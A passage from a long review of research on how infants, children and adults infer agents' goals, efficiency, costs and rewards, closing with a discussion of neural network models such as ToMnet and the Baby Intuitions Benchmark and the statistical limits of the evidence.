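| Liu and Spelke, second experiment | 6 months | The barriers became lower but still blocked nothing | High or low jump | No expectation of efficiency |
| Liu and Spelke, third experiment | 6 months | A low barrier blocked the way for the first time | High or low jump | Longer looking at the high jump |

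The second row comes from Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*. They showed 26 infants a person reaching for a ball in a high arc, although the barrier stood beyond the ball and was not in the way. After the barrier was removed, the infants looked for about as long at another arched reach as at a straight one.

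In the first three experiments, the agent's path was always clear, and the infants had already seen how it moved when nothing was in its way. To expect a direct approach, they would have had to ignore everything they had seen it do. In Liu and Spelke's third experiment, the ball faced an obstacle for the first time. Its earlier jumps didn't show how it would deal with one, so infants had to rely on a more general assumption. The 20 infants in this group looked significantly longer at the high jump (12.5 seconds) than at the low one (10.2 seconds).

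Liu and Spelke conclude that infants have an "overhypothesis" that agents minimise the cost of their actions. This general assumption guides what infants expect in each new situation, even from an agent that acted inefficiently in an earlier one. The infants could not have learned during the experiment that the ball moved efficiently, or that it always barely cleared its barriers, because it had done neither.

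Another reading of the result is that the infants saw no goal in the pointless jumps, and so learned nothing about how well the ball pursues goals. When a barrier then separated the ball from the cone, they could have judged each jump afresh. Both readings require infants to expect efficiency regardless of how the agent acted before, but only the earlier reading implies that they still expect it after judging an agent irrational.

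It is also unclear whether the ball's past behavior affected how long infants looked. An observer that inferred a low rationality parameter, β, from the pointless jumps should find a later high jump less surprising. Infants looked about 35 percent longer at the high jump when the ball had been efficient and about 21 percent longer when it had not. This difference was not significant, but groups of 20 are too small to rule out a substantial effect.

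### Do infants attribute beliefs and desires?

To explain these findings, Csibra and Gergely propose that infants take a teleological stance, a tendency to interpret events in terms of goals. Infants relate an action to an end state and the physical surroundings, and the three fit together only if the action is an efficient way to reach that end in those surroundings. An infant who knows the goal and the obstacles can predict the action, and one who sees the action and the obstacles can work out the goal, as in the chase. In principle, an infant could also infer a hidden obstacle from a detour.

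Csibra and Gergely (1998) argue in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that none of this requires the infant to think about minds, since the obstacle and the goal can both be facts about the world as the infant sees it. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) instead defend a mentalistic account, in which infants are born with a system for psychological reasoning that infers an agent's mental states and combines them with a principle of rationality to predict what the agent will do.

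The two accounts make the same predictions when the agent and the infant know the same facts, but different predictions when the agent is mistaken. Suppose a toy has moved to a new box without the agent's knowledge. An infant that considers only the real situation should expect the agent to go to the new box, while one that considers the agent's beliefs should expect the agent to go to the old one.

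Chuey and colleagues describe an experiment by Woo and Spelke in which 15-month-olds watched a puppet bear whose favourite toy moved from one box to another. One rabbit then opened the old box for the bear, and another opened the new one. When the rabbits had seen the toy move, 17 of 22 infants reached for the rabbit that opened the new box. When the rabbits had not seen it move, 19 of 24 reached for the one that opened the old box, even though the toy was no longer there. The infants seem to have judged each rabbit by what it believed and intended. This fits the mentalistic account, but it doesn't refute Csibra, who suggests that infants begin to combine goals with mental states in their second year.

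In *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, Premack and Premack (1997) offer a simpler explanation of the jumping ball. They argue that infants attribute a goal to the ball and expect it to have the motor competence to adjust when its path changes. In their view, rationality is an adult idea, and taking the shortest path is no more evidence of rationality than turning left to follow a target that turns left.

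They also object that if infants attribute goals only to rational agents, an irrational agent with a goal is impossible by definition. Any observer limited in this way would have serious difficulty telling a mistake from a preference. Csibra accepts that goal attribution and the evaluation of efficiency are inseparable in the teleological stance. But he describes the stance as an early bias, and an older child could recognise mistakes by other means.

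### Learning from one's own actions

A third group of researchers think infants learn about goals by acting. A baby that reaches for a rattle finds that its own movements serve a purpose, and may then see the same purpose in other people's reaches. If they are right, infants should understand an action only once they can perform it, and their understanding should grow with their skills.

Infants usually begin to reach for and grasp objects around four or five months. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave three-month-olds that ability early, with "sticky mittens" covered in Velcro that picked up Velcro-covered toys. Infants who used the mittens before watching an adult reach for toys responded to a change in her goal, as older infants do in Woodward's test, but infants who watched first did not. Robson and Kuhlmeier note that seeing somebody else use the mittens doesn't have this effect.

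These results show that a few minutes of action can change how an infant interprets a reach, but they don't show what the infant learned. Skerry and colleagues investigated this by giving three groups of 20 three-month-olds different experience. One group played for three minutes with Velcro mittens, one wore mittens without Velcro, and one had no training. All the infants then watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball, and saw arched and straight reaches after the barrier was removed.

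Only the infants with working mittens looked longer at the unnecessary arched reach, and the result held in another 26 infants with the same training. Their training had included no barriers to reach around, so it could hardly have taught them that people take detours only when they must. Skerry and colleagues suggest that the infants already expected efficient action and that training helped them recognise the goal. For example, they may have learned that a hand can pick up an object by touching it.

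Liu (2021) proposed that three-month-olds already see agents as pursuing goals through costly actions, but are unsure whether reaching is such an action. If so, showing them more clearly that a reach has an effect might work as well as training. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested 152 three-month-olds without mittens. When a person picked up an object, the infants showed no strong preference between efficient and inefficient reaches. When the person's touch changed the object's state, the infants looked longer at the inefficient reach, but not if the change came after a delay and without contact.

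Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, raises two further problems for the idea that infants learn about goals from their own actions. If infants experience their own reaching only as light, sound and movement, it is unclear how they would find a goal in that experience. Infants also understand actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a barrier.

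Infants' own experience also affects whether they recognise a goal. In work reviewed by Robson and Kuhlmeier, ten-month-olds who had practised pulling a toy towards them with a cane were sensitive to the goal of an adult using one, while infants who had only watched the practice were not. Infants may begin with a general expectation of efficiency and learn from experience what particular actions can achieve. Together, these two ideas fit the training studies better than either does alone.

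### A current goal without a known preference

An observer who knows that a woman is meeting a friend at a particular café can predict where she will walk without knowing which café she prefers. Infants seemed at first unable to make this kind of prediction. After an agent repeatedly approached the only object in sight, infants did not expect the agent to keep approaching it once a second object appeared. Some researchers concluded that infants had understood the agent's goal but could not use it to predict what the agent would do next, because they didn't know which of the two objects the agent preferred.

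Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, suspected that the infants had never attributed a goal to the agent. Repeated approaches to a solitary object show persistence, but they don't show that the agent chose it over anything else or had to get past an obstacle to reach it. They therefore added a wall. A red block went around the wall to reach a single object, taking a longer detour when it was wider. In the test, that object stood on the other side of the screen, and a new object stood in its old place.

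Three groups of 16 nine-month-olds watched the block move along similar paths, but the wall made the detour necessary only in the first group.

| First phase | Looking when the block went to the new object | Looking when it went to the old object |
|---|---|---|
| Wall made the detour necessary | 10.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| No wall | 5.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Wall too short to require such a long detour | 7.6 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

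Only the first group looked significantly longer when the block changed objects. These infants expected it to keep pursuing its goal, although they had no evidence of how much it liked the new object. Persistence alone was not enough to produce this expectation, since the infants who had seen no wall had watched an equally persistent block. The short wall tested whether the first group had seen the block as choosing the object over the wall. It also helps answer Premack and Premack's question of whether infants attribute a goal to an agent that jumps higher than it needs to. Nine-month-olds seem not to attribute a goal when a detour is much too long.

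The result separates a goal from a preference between the two objects, but it doesn't show that infants see the goal as temporary. They may have inferred that the block valued the first object highly because it had gone to some trouble to reach it. Other researchers later tested this inference directly. Hernik and Southgate excluded 19 infants from their first experiment, more than a third of those tested, mostly for fussiness or not finishing.

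Infants seem to attach goals to individuals. According to Robson and Kuhlmeier, they don't assume that one person will want what another wanted. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026), infants in a baseline condition looked longer when a scene turned out to contain two people instead of one, and evidence of contrary goals changed this pattern. The infants may have taken conflicting goals as a sign of two agents, but the difference between the conditions was only just significant.

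### Novelty, small samples and unpublished studies

Critics have long suspected that researchers mistake infants' reactions to novelty for surprise at an agent's behaviour. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* (2012) raises this possibility for Woodward's test. Nine-month-olds spent most of the first phase looking at the object the agent had chosen, so they might look longer when the agent goes to the other object simply because they have examined that object less. Woodward's inanimate object partly answers this objection, since touching a toy with it should also have drawn attention to that toy, though perhaps less strongly than a hand does.

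This criticism applies less well to the efficiency experiments, in which the surprising path is the familiar one. Csibra also describes an experiment that doesn't depend on looking time, in which 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a light with her forehead. Most infants copied this method when her hands had been free, but only a minority did when she had been using them to hold a blanket round her shoulders. They seem to have understood that she used her head because her hands were busy.

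Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, addressed the novelty question with a meta-analysis. They registered their plan in advance and combined the results of 76 published and unpublished studies. If infants looked longer at unexpected events only because these looked new, the infants who reacted strongly to unexpected events should also react strongly to visually new ones. According to OneNeuro (2024), a Johns Hopkins neuroscience group, the team instead found that an infant's age best predicted how long it looked at unexpected events, while how quickly it had lost interest earlier best predicted how long it looked at visually new ones.

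The meta-analysis supports the method in general, but it can't make up for small samples in individual experiments. With 20 infants, a difference in looking time has to be about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference were 0.3, only about one experiment in four would detect it, and each of those would overestimate it by more than half. If laboratories published only the significant results, the published effects would all be too large. Including unpublished studies, as Kunin and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but only to the extent that researchers share their unsuccessful experiments.

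Several laboratories have found that infants expect efficient action, using different ages, animations and actors, so this general finding is fairly secure. The evidence that infants expect efficiency even from an agent that has acted inefficiently before came at first from the 20 infants in Liu and Spelke's third experiment. Psychologists have since tested infants on related questions with the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of animations designed for comparing infants with neural networks.

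## How children and adults infer value from effort and risk

An infant who expects agents to act efficiently can predict how an agent will reach a goal, but not which goal it will choose or whether it will act at all. To predict those, the infant needs some idea of how much the agent wants each goal, which the agent's effort can provide.

In *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (2016), Jara-Ettinger, Gweon, Schulz and Tenenbaum built a general theory on this idea. They propose that people assume, from infancy, that others choose whatever gives them the most reward after subtracting the cost. The theory concerns how people think others decide, so it could be correct even if nobody decides this way. They compare it to our everyday understanding of physics, which is too simple but works well enough in daily life.

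### Reward minus cost

The utility of reaching state S by taking action A is:

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

Here R(S) is the reward of the state and C(A) is the cost of the action. The agent picks the plan with the highest utility, and does nothing if every plan has a utility below zero. If it acts, the reward must be greater than the cost. If it refuses, the cost must be greater. An observer who knows either the reward or the cost can therefore set limits on the other. In this invented example, both can range from 0 to 10:

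| What the observer knows | If the agent acts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The cost is 2 | The reward is 2 to 10 | The reward is 0 to 2 |
| The cost is 8 | The reward is 8 to 10 | The reward is 0 to 8 |
| The reward is 2 | The cost is 0 to 2 | The cost is 2 to 10 |
| The reward is 8 | The cost is 0 to 8 | The cost is 8 to 10 |

An agent that spends 8 units of effort to reach a goal must want it a lot, while one that spends 2 might want it a lot or only a little. Turning down a goal shows a lack of interest if reaching it would take little effort, but reveals very little about interest if it would take a lot. Observers can also learn about competence from refusals. Climbing the same wall takes more effort for a poor climber than a good one, so someone who gives up a large reward on top of a wall may be unable to climb it.

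The full model relaxes these limits. Agents act on the rewards and costs they expect, which may be wrong, and they choose between plans by the Boltzmann rule, so they often make mistakes when two plans are about equally good. When an agent hesitates between two plans, an observer can therefore infer that it probably values them about equally.

The equation does not determine which part of a plan is the reward. A woman who walks to a distant café may dislike coffee and enjoy the walk. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations only when this one fails. This default is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

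### Barriers, ramps and gaps

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants can infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it will make to reach it. In the first of three experiments, infants watched an animated character respond to two companions, one at a time. The character jumped over a low barrier to reach one companion but refused to jump a medium one, while for the other it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one.

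The barriers then disappeared, and the character, standing halfway between the two companions, went to one of them. If the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to get past, the first companion is worth between 1 and 2 units to the character and the second is worth between 2 and 3. The character should therefore choose the second when both are equally easy to reach.

The other two experiments replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different widths. In all three, infants looked longer when the character chose the companion for which it had made less effort:

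| What varied | Infants | Looking when it chose the lower-value companion | Looking when it chose the higher-value companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of barrier | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Steepness of ramp | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Width of gap | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The differences were between 0.40 and 0.50 standard deviations. Each result alone is only moderately strong, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.019, and the last two come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. But Liu and colleagues fixed their sample sizes and analyses in advance, and three similar results in a row are unlikely to be due to chance.

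Infants could not have succeeded by counting choices, because the character approached and refused each companion equally often. It also made the same sounds for both, so infants couldn't compare its enthusiasm. The ramps controlled for the distance and speed of its movements. With the gaps, every jump reached the same height, so infants could not have been relying simply on an expectation that agents climb higher for things they like.

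Liu and colleagues also compared several computational models of what the infants might be doing. Only a model that combined general notions of cost and reward could account for these results and those of earlier infant experiments. Models that used only costs, only rewards or particular visual cues could not. It is less clear how infants understand cost. They may think of how tiring an action feels or how much physical force it takes. Ten-month-olds can't jump over barriers themselves, so they have not learned the cost of these actions by performing them.

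### Identical jumps over deeper trenches

Climbing a cliff without a rope takes effort and also puts the climber's life at risk. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) tested whether infants think an agent weighs danger against its goal, as it does effort. They varied the depth of the trench instead of its width, so the character's jumps looked the same, and the character never fell. Before the jumps, infants saw a ball fall into each trench. The ball stayed intact in the shallow trench, broke into 5 pieces in the medium one and shattered into 100 in the deep one.

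In the first experiment, 32 infants aged 13 months saw the character jump over deeper trenches for one companion than for the other. When the character could then reach both without jumping, infants looked for 24.6 seconds if it chose the companion for which it had risked less and 21.5 seconds if it chose the one for which it had risked more. In the second experiment, the character had to jump over either a deep trench or a shallow one to reach one of two identical companions. Another 30 infants looked for 26.5 seconds when it chose the deep trench and 21.6 seconds when it chose the shallow one.

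These infants might have connected deep trenches with the sight and sound of breaking. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the second experiment with a soft ball that regained its shape after landing. The 42 infants, aged 12 to 15 months, watched at home over video calls and again looked longer at the deeper jump (22.4 seconds versus 17.6). They did not look longer at the deep trench when a star appeared above it instead of the character, so depth alone did not explain their longer looking.

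In all these value experiments, the character faced the same medium obstacle for both companions and crossed it for only one. Infants could therefore have identified its favourite by comparing only those two events. Liu and colleagues report evidence against this explanation for the danger experiment.

Ten-month-olds gave mixed results when Liu and colleagues tested 102 of them on the same tasks:

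- They showed no sign of inferring value from danger (19.5 seconds against 19.2).
- In the laboratory, they looked longer when the character chose the deeper trench (25.0 seconds against 20.3).
- Over video calls, they did not (16.0 seconds against 18.2).

Older and younger infants differed significantly in the pooled data on choosing between trenches, but not in inferring value from danger, so it is unclear whether the ability to make that inference develops after ten months. Most ten-month-olds can't yet walk on their own, and Liu and colleagues suggest that infants may learn about danger from their own falls or from their parents' reactions.

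Danger can enter the utility equation in two ways. One is to subtract a separate amount, D(A), for how dangerous the action is:

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A) − D(A)

The other is to consider every possible outcome, weighted by its probability:

U(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) R(Sᵢ) − C(A)

Suppose reaching a companion is worth 10 units, the jump costs 1 and it succeeds 95 percent of the time. If falling into a shallow trench is worth −2 units and falling into a deep one is worth −100, the second formula gives the jump a utility of 8.4 over the shallow trench and 3.5 over the deep one. Both formulas fit the looking times. To use the second, an infant would have to imagine a fall that never happens, while the first requires only a sense that jumping over deep trenches is bad.

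### When the costlier option is to work together

The 14-month-olds in *Better Together* saw two agents that each wanted an apple behind some blocks. Depending on the route, each agent had to push either its own large block three times or a small block once. The 24 infants looked longer when the agents took the harder route (10.3 seconds) than when they took the easier one (8.1 seconds), as the calculus predicts.

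A second experiment replaced the two large blocks with a single block of the same total size, which the agents pushed together. Each agent still exerted as much effort as before, and the easy route had not changed. But another 24 infants now looked longer when the agents took the *easy* route (7.5 seconds versus 6.0), as though they had expected the agents to cooperate. In a third experiment, both routes required cooperation, one with three pushes from each agent and the other with two. Infants showed no significant preference.

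Low-level cues could explain some of these results. Infants in the first experiment may have looked longer at the higher-effort route because it showed more pushes. This can't explain the second experiment, where infants looked longer at the route with fewer pushes. But that route had two blocks instead of one, which may be why they looked longer at it. *Better Together* acknowledges these alternatives but considers cooperation the simpler explanation.

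If infants did expect cooperation, they may have treated working together as an extra reward that outweighed the effort. Or they may expect agents to cooperate whenever they can, without weighing effort against reward. The third experiment doesn't settle this, because infants may not have noticed a difference of one push. The distinction matters because a researcher who can add a new reward after each surprising result can make the calculus fit any result. Researchers could support the first explanation by showing that infants expect agents to work separately once cooperating takes enough effort.

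### What preschoolers infer about competence and motives

Older children can answer questions, so researchers can test their inferences more directly. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* describes several such experiments.

In one experiment, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The puppet chose each snack equally often, but the children inferred that it preferred crackers, since it may have chosen the cookies only because they were easier to get.

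Other children met two puppets, one that preferred crackers and one that liked crackers and cookies equally. The experimenters put the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers. The other puppet had no reason to climb, so its choice gave no evidence of whether it could. Neither puppet had tried to climb, so the children couldn't have based their answer on seeing one fail.

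Children also use this kind of reasoning to judge what an agent knows. An agent that knows how much it will like something should rarely regret choosing it. Four-year-olds saw two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one puppet said "yuck". The children inferred that this puppet was the one that had never seen the fruits before. They could also guess which puppet had said "yuck" if they knew which one was unfamiliar with the fruits.

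Even two-year-olds seem to consider cost when they judge someone's motives. They watched one puppet make a toy play music on its first try, while another needed several tries. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The toddlers still preferred to play with the more competent puppet, but judged the less competent one nicer. Before any refusal, they had judged the competent puppet nicer, so they were not simply siding with the one that struggled. The competent puppet could have helped easily, so it probably didn't want to, whereas the other may just have found helping too much effort.

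The same reasoning may explain how toddlers infer preferences from samples. At 20 months, children who see someone take three frogs in a row from a box of mostly ducks infer that the person prefers frogs, but they don't infer this if the box contains mostly frogs. Taking whatever comes to hand takes the least effort, and it would usually produce ducks from the first box and frogs from the second. Only someone who wanted frogs would make the effort to search for them among the ducks.

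These experiments show that young children can tell "can't" from "won't", as an observer must to separate competence from preference. But the researchers made the problem much easier than usual. In the climbing experiment, they told the children what each puppet liked, so the children had to infer only its ability. A child who knew neither the puppet's preferences nor its ability could not have told whether the first puppet was a poor climber or simply liked cookies.

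### Fitting inverse planning to adults' judgments

With adults, researchers can compare exact predictions with detailed ratings. Baker and colleagues did this in 2009 with animated figures in mazes, in the study that included the errand experiment described earlier. In the first experiment, 16 people watched figures move towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the ratings with a model's predictions as follows:

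1. They described the maze as an MDP in which each step costs 1 unit, or √2 units if it is diagonal, until the figure reaches its goal.
2. They used the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule to turn the observed moves into a probability for each goal.
3. They scaled each participant's ratings to add up to 1, averaged them and measured their correlation with the model's probabilities across 99 animations.

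In a second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the figure had in mind earlier. Baker and colleagues tested three models of the figure's goals, plus a simple rule that the figure is probably heading for whatever its last move brought it closer to. They used a statistical check to avoid favouring more flexible models.

| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal |
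|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with changing goals did best in both experiments. Its lead over the last-move rule was statistically significant but small, because the two usually make the same predictions. They tend to agree when an agent goes straight to its goal, because every step then moves the agent towards it.

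They differed most in mazes where a wall had a gap. In some animations, the figure walked around the end of the wall although the gap was a shortcut to goal B. Its latest moves then fitted A and B equally well, so the last-move rule gave both about the same probability. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since a figure heading for B would probably have gone through the gap. To infer this, they had to consider a route the figure had not taken. The planning models also accounted for that route.

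In the errand experiment, however, the model with a possible stop did best. Baker and colleagues suggest that people assume different kinds of goals in different experiments because they choose the kind that best explains everything they have seen. In each experiment, the model that made the animations most probable also best matched people's ratings.

The best-fitting rationality parameter, β, also differed between experiments. For the most accurate model, it was 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the errand experiment. Before the second, participants read that scientists were unsure how the figures decided where to go, so they may have assumed the figures were less rational. But judging an earlier goal may also have been harder, and participants who are unsure of the answer give flatter ratings, which a model can reproduce with a lower β. The fit can't distinguish doubt about the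 figures' rationality from participants' doubt about their own judgments.

### Inferring costs and rewards from one path

In the mazes, every part of the floor was equally easy to cross, so people only had to infer the goal. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* describes a test in which a figure crossed a map with two kinds of terrain, blue and pink, and could collect an orange package, a white package, or neither on the way. People had to infer both how hard each terrain was for the figure to cross and how much it valued each package.

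An observer can infer a lot from one path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the figure crosses 7 blue squares when it could have crossed 4 pink ones. If it chooses perfectly, crossing a pink square must take at least 1.75 times as much effort as crossing a blue one. Suppose it then goes 4 blue squares out of its way for the white package, when the orange one would have taken only 2. The white package must be worth at least the effort of crossing 4 blue squares to the figure, and its value must exceed the orange one's by at least the effort of crossing 2. As usual, the observer can infer these values only relative to one another.

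A separate paper with the same main title, *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, found that a model of this kind fitted adults' inferences better than a model that inferred only the figure's goal. *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding* presented a fuller version of the theory in 2020. According to Project Awesome's page for the paper, the model accurately predicts how people infer an agent's costs and rewards. It distinguishes desires, goals and intentions so that it can handle longer sequences of actions with several objects. For example, someone may want both packages, decide to get only the white one and then plan a particular route to it.

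### Could simpler rules give the same answers?

An observer who seems to reason about an agent's costs and rewards may instead be using a few simple rules, such as "agents like what they cross big obstacles to reach". Liu and colleagues' experiments with barriers, ramps and gaps ruled out several rules about movement, but this rule would give the right answer in all three. The mixed results for deep trenches at ten months count against it, since a deep trench also looks like a big obstacle, but the evidence is weak because ten-month-olds' reactions to deeper trenches did not differ significantly from their reactions to wider gaps. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* calls for experiments that set the length, straightness, duration and energy of a path against one another, to find out whether infants have a general idea of cost.

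Simple rules explain the preschoolers' answers less convincingly. The two puppets in the climbing experiment made the same choice, so no rule about their movements could distinguish them. Children had to combine the choice with what each puppet liked. Ullman, Baker and colleagues found in *Help or Hinder* that adults' judgments about whether one agent was helping or hindering another were better explained by inverse planning than by visual cues. An observer has to know what an agent is trying to do in order to recognise that another agent is helping it.

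Even a very good fit doesn't show that people calculate this way. Baker and colleagues compared their models with the average ratings of 16 people. If some of them planned backwards from the goal and others relied mostly on the last move, the average could match a model that none of them was using. The researchers also gave the models facts they had not told participants, such as how much effort each step took, assuming that people already know roughly how movement works.

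People could also reach the same judgments by imagining themselves in the agent's place and asking where they would be going. They would then rely on their own planning and need no theory of how other people decide. Baker and colleagues note that their models fit this account too. They propose testing whether the way observers plan their own routes predicts how they interpret other people's. For example, someone who always avoids stairs might see a detour around a staircase as normal and not look for another reason.

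An observer who assumes that others plan well will sometimes mistake poor planning for a lack of motivation. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* gives the example of someone who fails to help when helping would have been easy. People may conclude that he didn't care, when in fact he meant to help but planned his day badly.

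## Neural networks that expect efficiency from inefficient agents

Training can lead a neural network to treat every agent as a good planner, even if nobody programmed in that assumption. A network trained on thousands of examples learns whatever the agents in them have in common. If they all took the shortest path, the network may predict the shortest path even for an agent that never takes it.

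Researchers measure a network's surprise by its prediction error, since they can't measure looking time as they would with infants. Saying that a network expects an efficient path means only that its prediction error is lower on that path than on an inefficient one.

### How ToMnet learns about an agent

Most of the observers described so far use a forward model that a researcher wrote, such as the Boltzmann rule. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead trained a network called ToMnet to learn its own forward model from examples. It has three parts:

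1. The character network turns each of an agent's past episodes into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds these vectors together.
2. The mental-state network makes a second vector from what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
3. The prediction network takes both vectors and the current state, and gives a probability for each possible next action. It can also predict which object the agent will take and which squares it will visit.

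Training adjusts the numerical weights of all three parts together until the predictions match what the agents did. The weights come to reflect what the agents have in common, while each vector reflects what is particular to one agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the vectors to a posterior.

Their first agents chose at random among five actions, each agent with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, most agents repeated the same action almost every time. In another, most agents varied their actions. Suppose an observer has seen an agent move left once. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it moves left the next time is:

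(1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

Here α is 0.01 for the repetitive population and 3 for the varied one, so the chance is 96 percent in the first and 25 percent in the second. ToMnet's predictions came close to those of this formula, which it was never given. When trained on both populations together, it also learned to tell which population an agent came from.

In a second experiment, agents walked through mazes containing four objects, and each agent had its own favourite. The penalty for each step was 0.01 units for most agents but 0.5 for a fifth of them, so those agents usually took the nearest object. ToMnet could distinguish the two kinds of agent after seeing a single path. If an agent had gone a long way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the orange object from anywhere in a new maze. An agent that had taken the nearest object was predicted to probably take a nearby one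 again. ToMnet separated strong preferences from high step penalties without computing a reward function.

The agents in a third experiment were neural networks. Some could not see the maze, some could see the squares around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet received no labels for these types, but it learned to predict that a blind agent would walk until it hit a wall and then turn. ToMnet can therefore learn to predict poor performance from some agents when its training includes them.

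### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, tested whether networks of this kind share infants' expectations about agents. BIB consists of short animations, seen from above, of a simple shape moving around a grid with barriers and objects. Each test episode has eight familiarization trials that show how the agent behaves, followed by an expected or unexpected ending. In most tasks, the unexpected ending looks like the earlier trials but doesn't fit the agent's goal, while the expected ending fits the goal but looks different. A network gets a pair of endings right if its largest single-frame error is higher for the unexpected ending, so guessing scores 50 percent.

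Before the test, the networks learn from 28,000 other episodes of four kinds:

- an agent goes to the only object in the grid, around any barriers (10,000 episodes)
- an agent keeps choosing the same one of two objects, both right next to it (10,000)
- a new agent replaces the first one partway through (4,000)
- an agent uses a key to get out of an enclosure (4,000)

All of these episodes end as expected, so a network gets no examples of implausible behaviour and has to combine what it learned from different kinds of episodes.

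Gandhi and colleagues concentrated on three networks modelled on ToMnet. Two of them predict the agent's next action. One reads the familiarization trials in order, using a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. The other averages over moments picked at random from the trials. The third network also reads the trials in order, but predicts the next frame of the video. These were their scores, in percent:

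| Network | Efficient path or the agent's old path | Efficient path or a wasteful one of equal duration | Efficient or inefficient record | Preferred object or its old location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts actions, averages over moments | 94.0 | 99.1 | 73.8 | 26.3 |
| Predicts actions, reads in order | 92.8 | 99.1 | 56.5 | 48.3 |
| Predicts frames, reads in order | 99.2 | 99.9 | 50.1 | 47.6 |

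In the first two tests, an agent that has always gone efficiently around a barrier faces a scene where the barrier has moved or disappeared. The networks almost always had a larger error when the agent then took a wasteful path than when it took an efficient one.

In the third test, two agents follow identical paths during the familiarization trials. These paths are efficient for one agent because a barrier is in its way, but they are pointless detours for the other, which has nothing in its way. Both agents then take the same wasteful path in the test. Gandhi and colleagues reasoned from earlier infant studies that this path should surprise an observer who had seen the efficient agent, but not one who had seen the inefficient agent. The two recurrent networks barely distinguished between the agents, and the third network did so only some of the time. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that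 the networks over-generalized efficiency to agents that had behaved irrationally.

The last column shows that the networks had learned little about what individual agents want. The two recurrent networks predicted that an agent would go to the nearer object in about 70 percent of trials, whichever object it had chosen before. The network that averages over moments predicted that the agent would return to the same place instead of the same object.

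The near-perfect efficiency scores also depended on the simple flat animations. With three-dimensional versions, the frame-predicting network scored 66 and 75 percent on the first two tests.

### The opposite conclusion about infants

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed BIB episodes to 11-month-olds over video calls and tested similar networks on the same videos. They reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that infants expect efficiency from previously inefficient agents and networks don't.

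The two papers compared different endings:

| | Gandhi and colleagues | Stojnić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier behaviour | Efficient in one episode, inefficient in the other | Inefficient |
| Endings compared | The same wasteful path in both episodes | An efficient path and a wasteful one |
| Score | Share of pairs with the larger error after the efficient record | Average error for each ending, rescaled within the task |

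Counting pairs also gives a tiny difference in error as much weight as a large one. Stojnić and colleagues instead averaged the errors and converted them to z-scores, which measure distance from the task's average in standard deviations. They did the same with infants' looking times so they could compare the two.

Some invented errors show how both sets of results could be true of the same network:

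| Observer | Efficient record, efficient path | Efficient record, wasteful path | Inefficient record, efficient path | Inefficient record, wasteful path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects efficiency from everyone | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Predicts badly after an unfamiliar record | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adjusts to the record, as BIB intends | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The 2021 test compares errors on the two wasteful paths. An observer who expects efficiency from everyone would make the same error on both paths, and so would one who predicts badly after an unfamiliar record. Both would score about 50 percent, so a score near chance can't establish that a network expects efficiency from an inefficient agent.

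The 2023 test compares the two paths that follow an inefficient record. An observer who expects efficiency from everyone would be more surprised by the wasteful path, but Stojnić and colleagues report that the networks did not show this expectation. An inefficient record may instead have made their predictions worse. This evidence makes "over-generalized efficiency" a doubtful description of the original networks, although they did largely fail to use the record in the way BIB requires.

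The claim about infants is also uncertain. When the agent had been efficient, 47 infants looked significantly longer at the inefficient path than at the efficient one (p = 0.008). When it had been inefficient, 49 infants showed no significant difference in looking time (p = 0.119). But Stojnić and colleagues found no significant difference between infants' reactions in the two tasks (p = 0.484).

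They interpret this as a default expectation of efficiency that covers both agents, which would fit Liu and Spelke's conclusion about six-month-olds. But finding no difference between two tasks is weak evidence that there is none, and the direct test of the inefficient agent was not significant. If the true effect were half as large as with the efficient agent, a test with 49 infants would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Infants may have a weak expectation of efficiency from the inefficient agent or none at all.

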